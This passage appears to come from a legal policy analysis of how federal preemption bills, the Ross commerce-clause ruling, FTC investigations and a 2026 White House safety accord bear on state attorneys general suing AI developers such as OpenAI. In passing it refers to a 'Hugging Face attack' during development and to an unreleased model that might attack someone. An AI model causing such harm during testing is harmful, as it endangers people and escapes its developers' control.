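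The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let state attorneys general sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. It would displace state law only where the two conflict.

| Proposal | Words that matter most | Likely effect on a UDAP suit |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, 2025 | general laws survive if they treat AI like comparable systems | survives, after a fight over what is comparable |
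| Senate compromise, 2025 | UDAP laws survive without an undue or disproportionate burden | depends on how a judge sees the burden |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, 2026 | no state laws "targeting the development of AI models" | survives if it concerns advertising or the finished product |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | displaces only conflicting state law | survives |

Under the Obernolte–Trahan wording, Arizona could still sue over false safety claims and Kentucky over weak age checks. States probably could not enforce their frontier AI laws against developers. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because it applies general laws to something that happened during development. It should survive under the reasoning of the "light" cigarettes case, but OpenAI would argue that Congress meant to prevent orders about how it tests unreleased models. The attorneys general should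 press for a sentence that expressly preserves UDAP and nuisance suits, which would settle the question.

The states' case against Meta took almost three years from filing to settlement, about as long as the ban would last. If the ban also covered conduct during those years, a state might never be able to sue over that conduct, even after the ban expired. A new ban could also disturb existing settlements, since a company could ask the judge to release it from the settlement's terms on model testing because the law had changed.

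In June, negotiators were also discussing a deal in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws and pass child safety rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that there was no agreement or bill text, and that a coalition of states had subpoenaed OpenAI the same day. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Bills not passed by early January 2027 die with the current Congress.

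### The case for one national rule

Industry's main argument for preemption is that a language model is a single product with a national market. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Complying with fifty sets of rules also costs a start-up proportionately far more than it costs Google.

This is a good argument for national rules on how developers train and test models, but a much weaker one against UDAP suits. Most businesses have been subject to some version of these laws for more than 40 years, though banks, airlines and car makers have all argued about federal preemption. A description of ChatGPT that is truthful in Iowa is also truthful in Oregon. The argument is somewhat stronger when an attorney general uses a consumer law to demand detailed rules for model development, as Florida's has.

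The attorneys general object to federal laws that take away state power and put little in its place, not to federal law as such. In September 2026, 26 of them asked Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Congress could set one standard and let the states enforce it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act does roughly this. The FTC writes the rules, state attorneys general can sue under them, and the act overrides inconsistent state rules. A similar AI law would give companies one standard without leaving enforcement to a single agency whose priorities change with the president. States would still disagree about which cases to bring, but that is a smaller problem than disagreement about what the law requires.

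### Orders that reach beyond a state's borders

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. Trump's order lists this as a ground for challenging state AI laws. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* made the argument harder to win.

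California banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. Pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also lost, by five votes to four, under a second test, which invalidates a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about that test.

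Iowa's pig farmers were on the losing side of the ruling, but the state can now use it against a company in California. If OpenAI responds to an Iowa order by changing ChatGPT for everyone, the national effect does not by itself make the order unconstitutional. The company chose to sell one product everywhere, much as a pork producer might choose to raise all its pigs to California's standard.

Even after the ruling, a state law that directly controls dealings with no connection to the state remains vulnerable to challenge. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a Minnesota law on drug prices because the law governed sales between companies outside the state, even though the drugs later reached Minnesota patients. That court also covers Arkansas, Iowa and Nebraska, but its rulings do not bind those states' own courts.

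| Order | Position after *Ross* |
|---|---|
| Iowa: change the chatbot offered to Iowans | strong, even if the company changes it everywhere |
| California: add safeguards to tests in San Francisco | strong, because the conduct is inside the state |
| Florida: offer no new model in Florida without an independent safety test | fairly strong, because it sets a condition on local sales |
| Florida: stop developing new models without independent safeguards | weak, because it controls work in another state |

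Florida could therefore improve its request by limiting it to models offered in Florida. But the narrower request would not stop an unreleased model from attacking someone, which is the danger Florida cites. California is the state best placed to address that danger, because OpenAI runs its business there. Congress would be better placed than any state, since a developer can move its tests from one state to another.

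The limit also matters less in a settlement, because a company can accept nationwide terms, as Meta did.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

While some federal officials were trying to restrain the states, others began investigating the same companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the FTC's probe started in summer 2026. On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The demands covered safety, marketing and privacy, and the agency planned to make senior executives testify.

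A federal investigation does not pause or replace a state one. The FTC can examine conduct nationwide and may get records that a small state office would struggle to obtain. States can often win money more easily, because many can seek penalties for a first violation and the FTC generally cannot. An FTC order could also leave some state claims unresolved. If it dealt only with false statements about security, Florida would still have its claims about children.

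An FTC settlement might nevertheless weaken some state cases. If the settlement already gives OpenAI an outside auditor, a judge may doubt that a second is necessary. Some state statutes also defer to federal law. Texas exempts practices that specific FTC rules authorise, and Florida exempts those that federal law specifically permits. A general policy statement would not normally qualify, but a detailed FTC rule on chatbots could give OpenAI a defence even if it did not preempt state law.

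### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies set dates in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

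| Date | Commitment | Evidence a state could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety | staff names, duties and start dates |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an outside auditor | the contract, including what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a roadmap for technical controls | the published roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls | the standards, with the date of adoption |
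| 31 January 2027 | aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | the minutes |

The accord cannot displace state law because it is neither a statute nor an agency rule. A company that keeps every promise in it can still deceive its users. It also does not cover Character.AI, which did not sign.

OpenAI's commitments could still help the states. A pledge to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to check than a claim to take safety seriously. If OpenAI missed the date while telling customers that outsiders audit its models, an attorney general would have a simple deception case. The commitments could also help an unfairness case, since a company that has agreed to monitor its models can hardly argue that monitoring is impractical.

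However, the dates are weak evidence of the audits' quality. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire a friendly firm on 30 December, give it a narrow task and still keep the promise. The companies also write their own minimum standards, the arrangement that let Facebook pass its privacy assessments. A state settlement could fill these gaps by requiring the same auditor to run specified tests, see the raw logs and report to the attorney general by a fixed date.

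The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. States could more easily use binding federal standards as evidence of what a careful developer does. But if Congress enacted the standards with a clause barring states from enforcing any law "relating to" AI safety, the companies could be bound by the standards but protected from most of the lawsuits described here.
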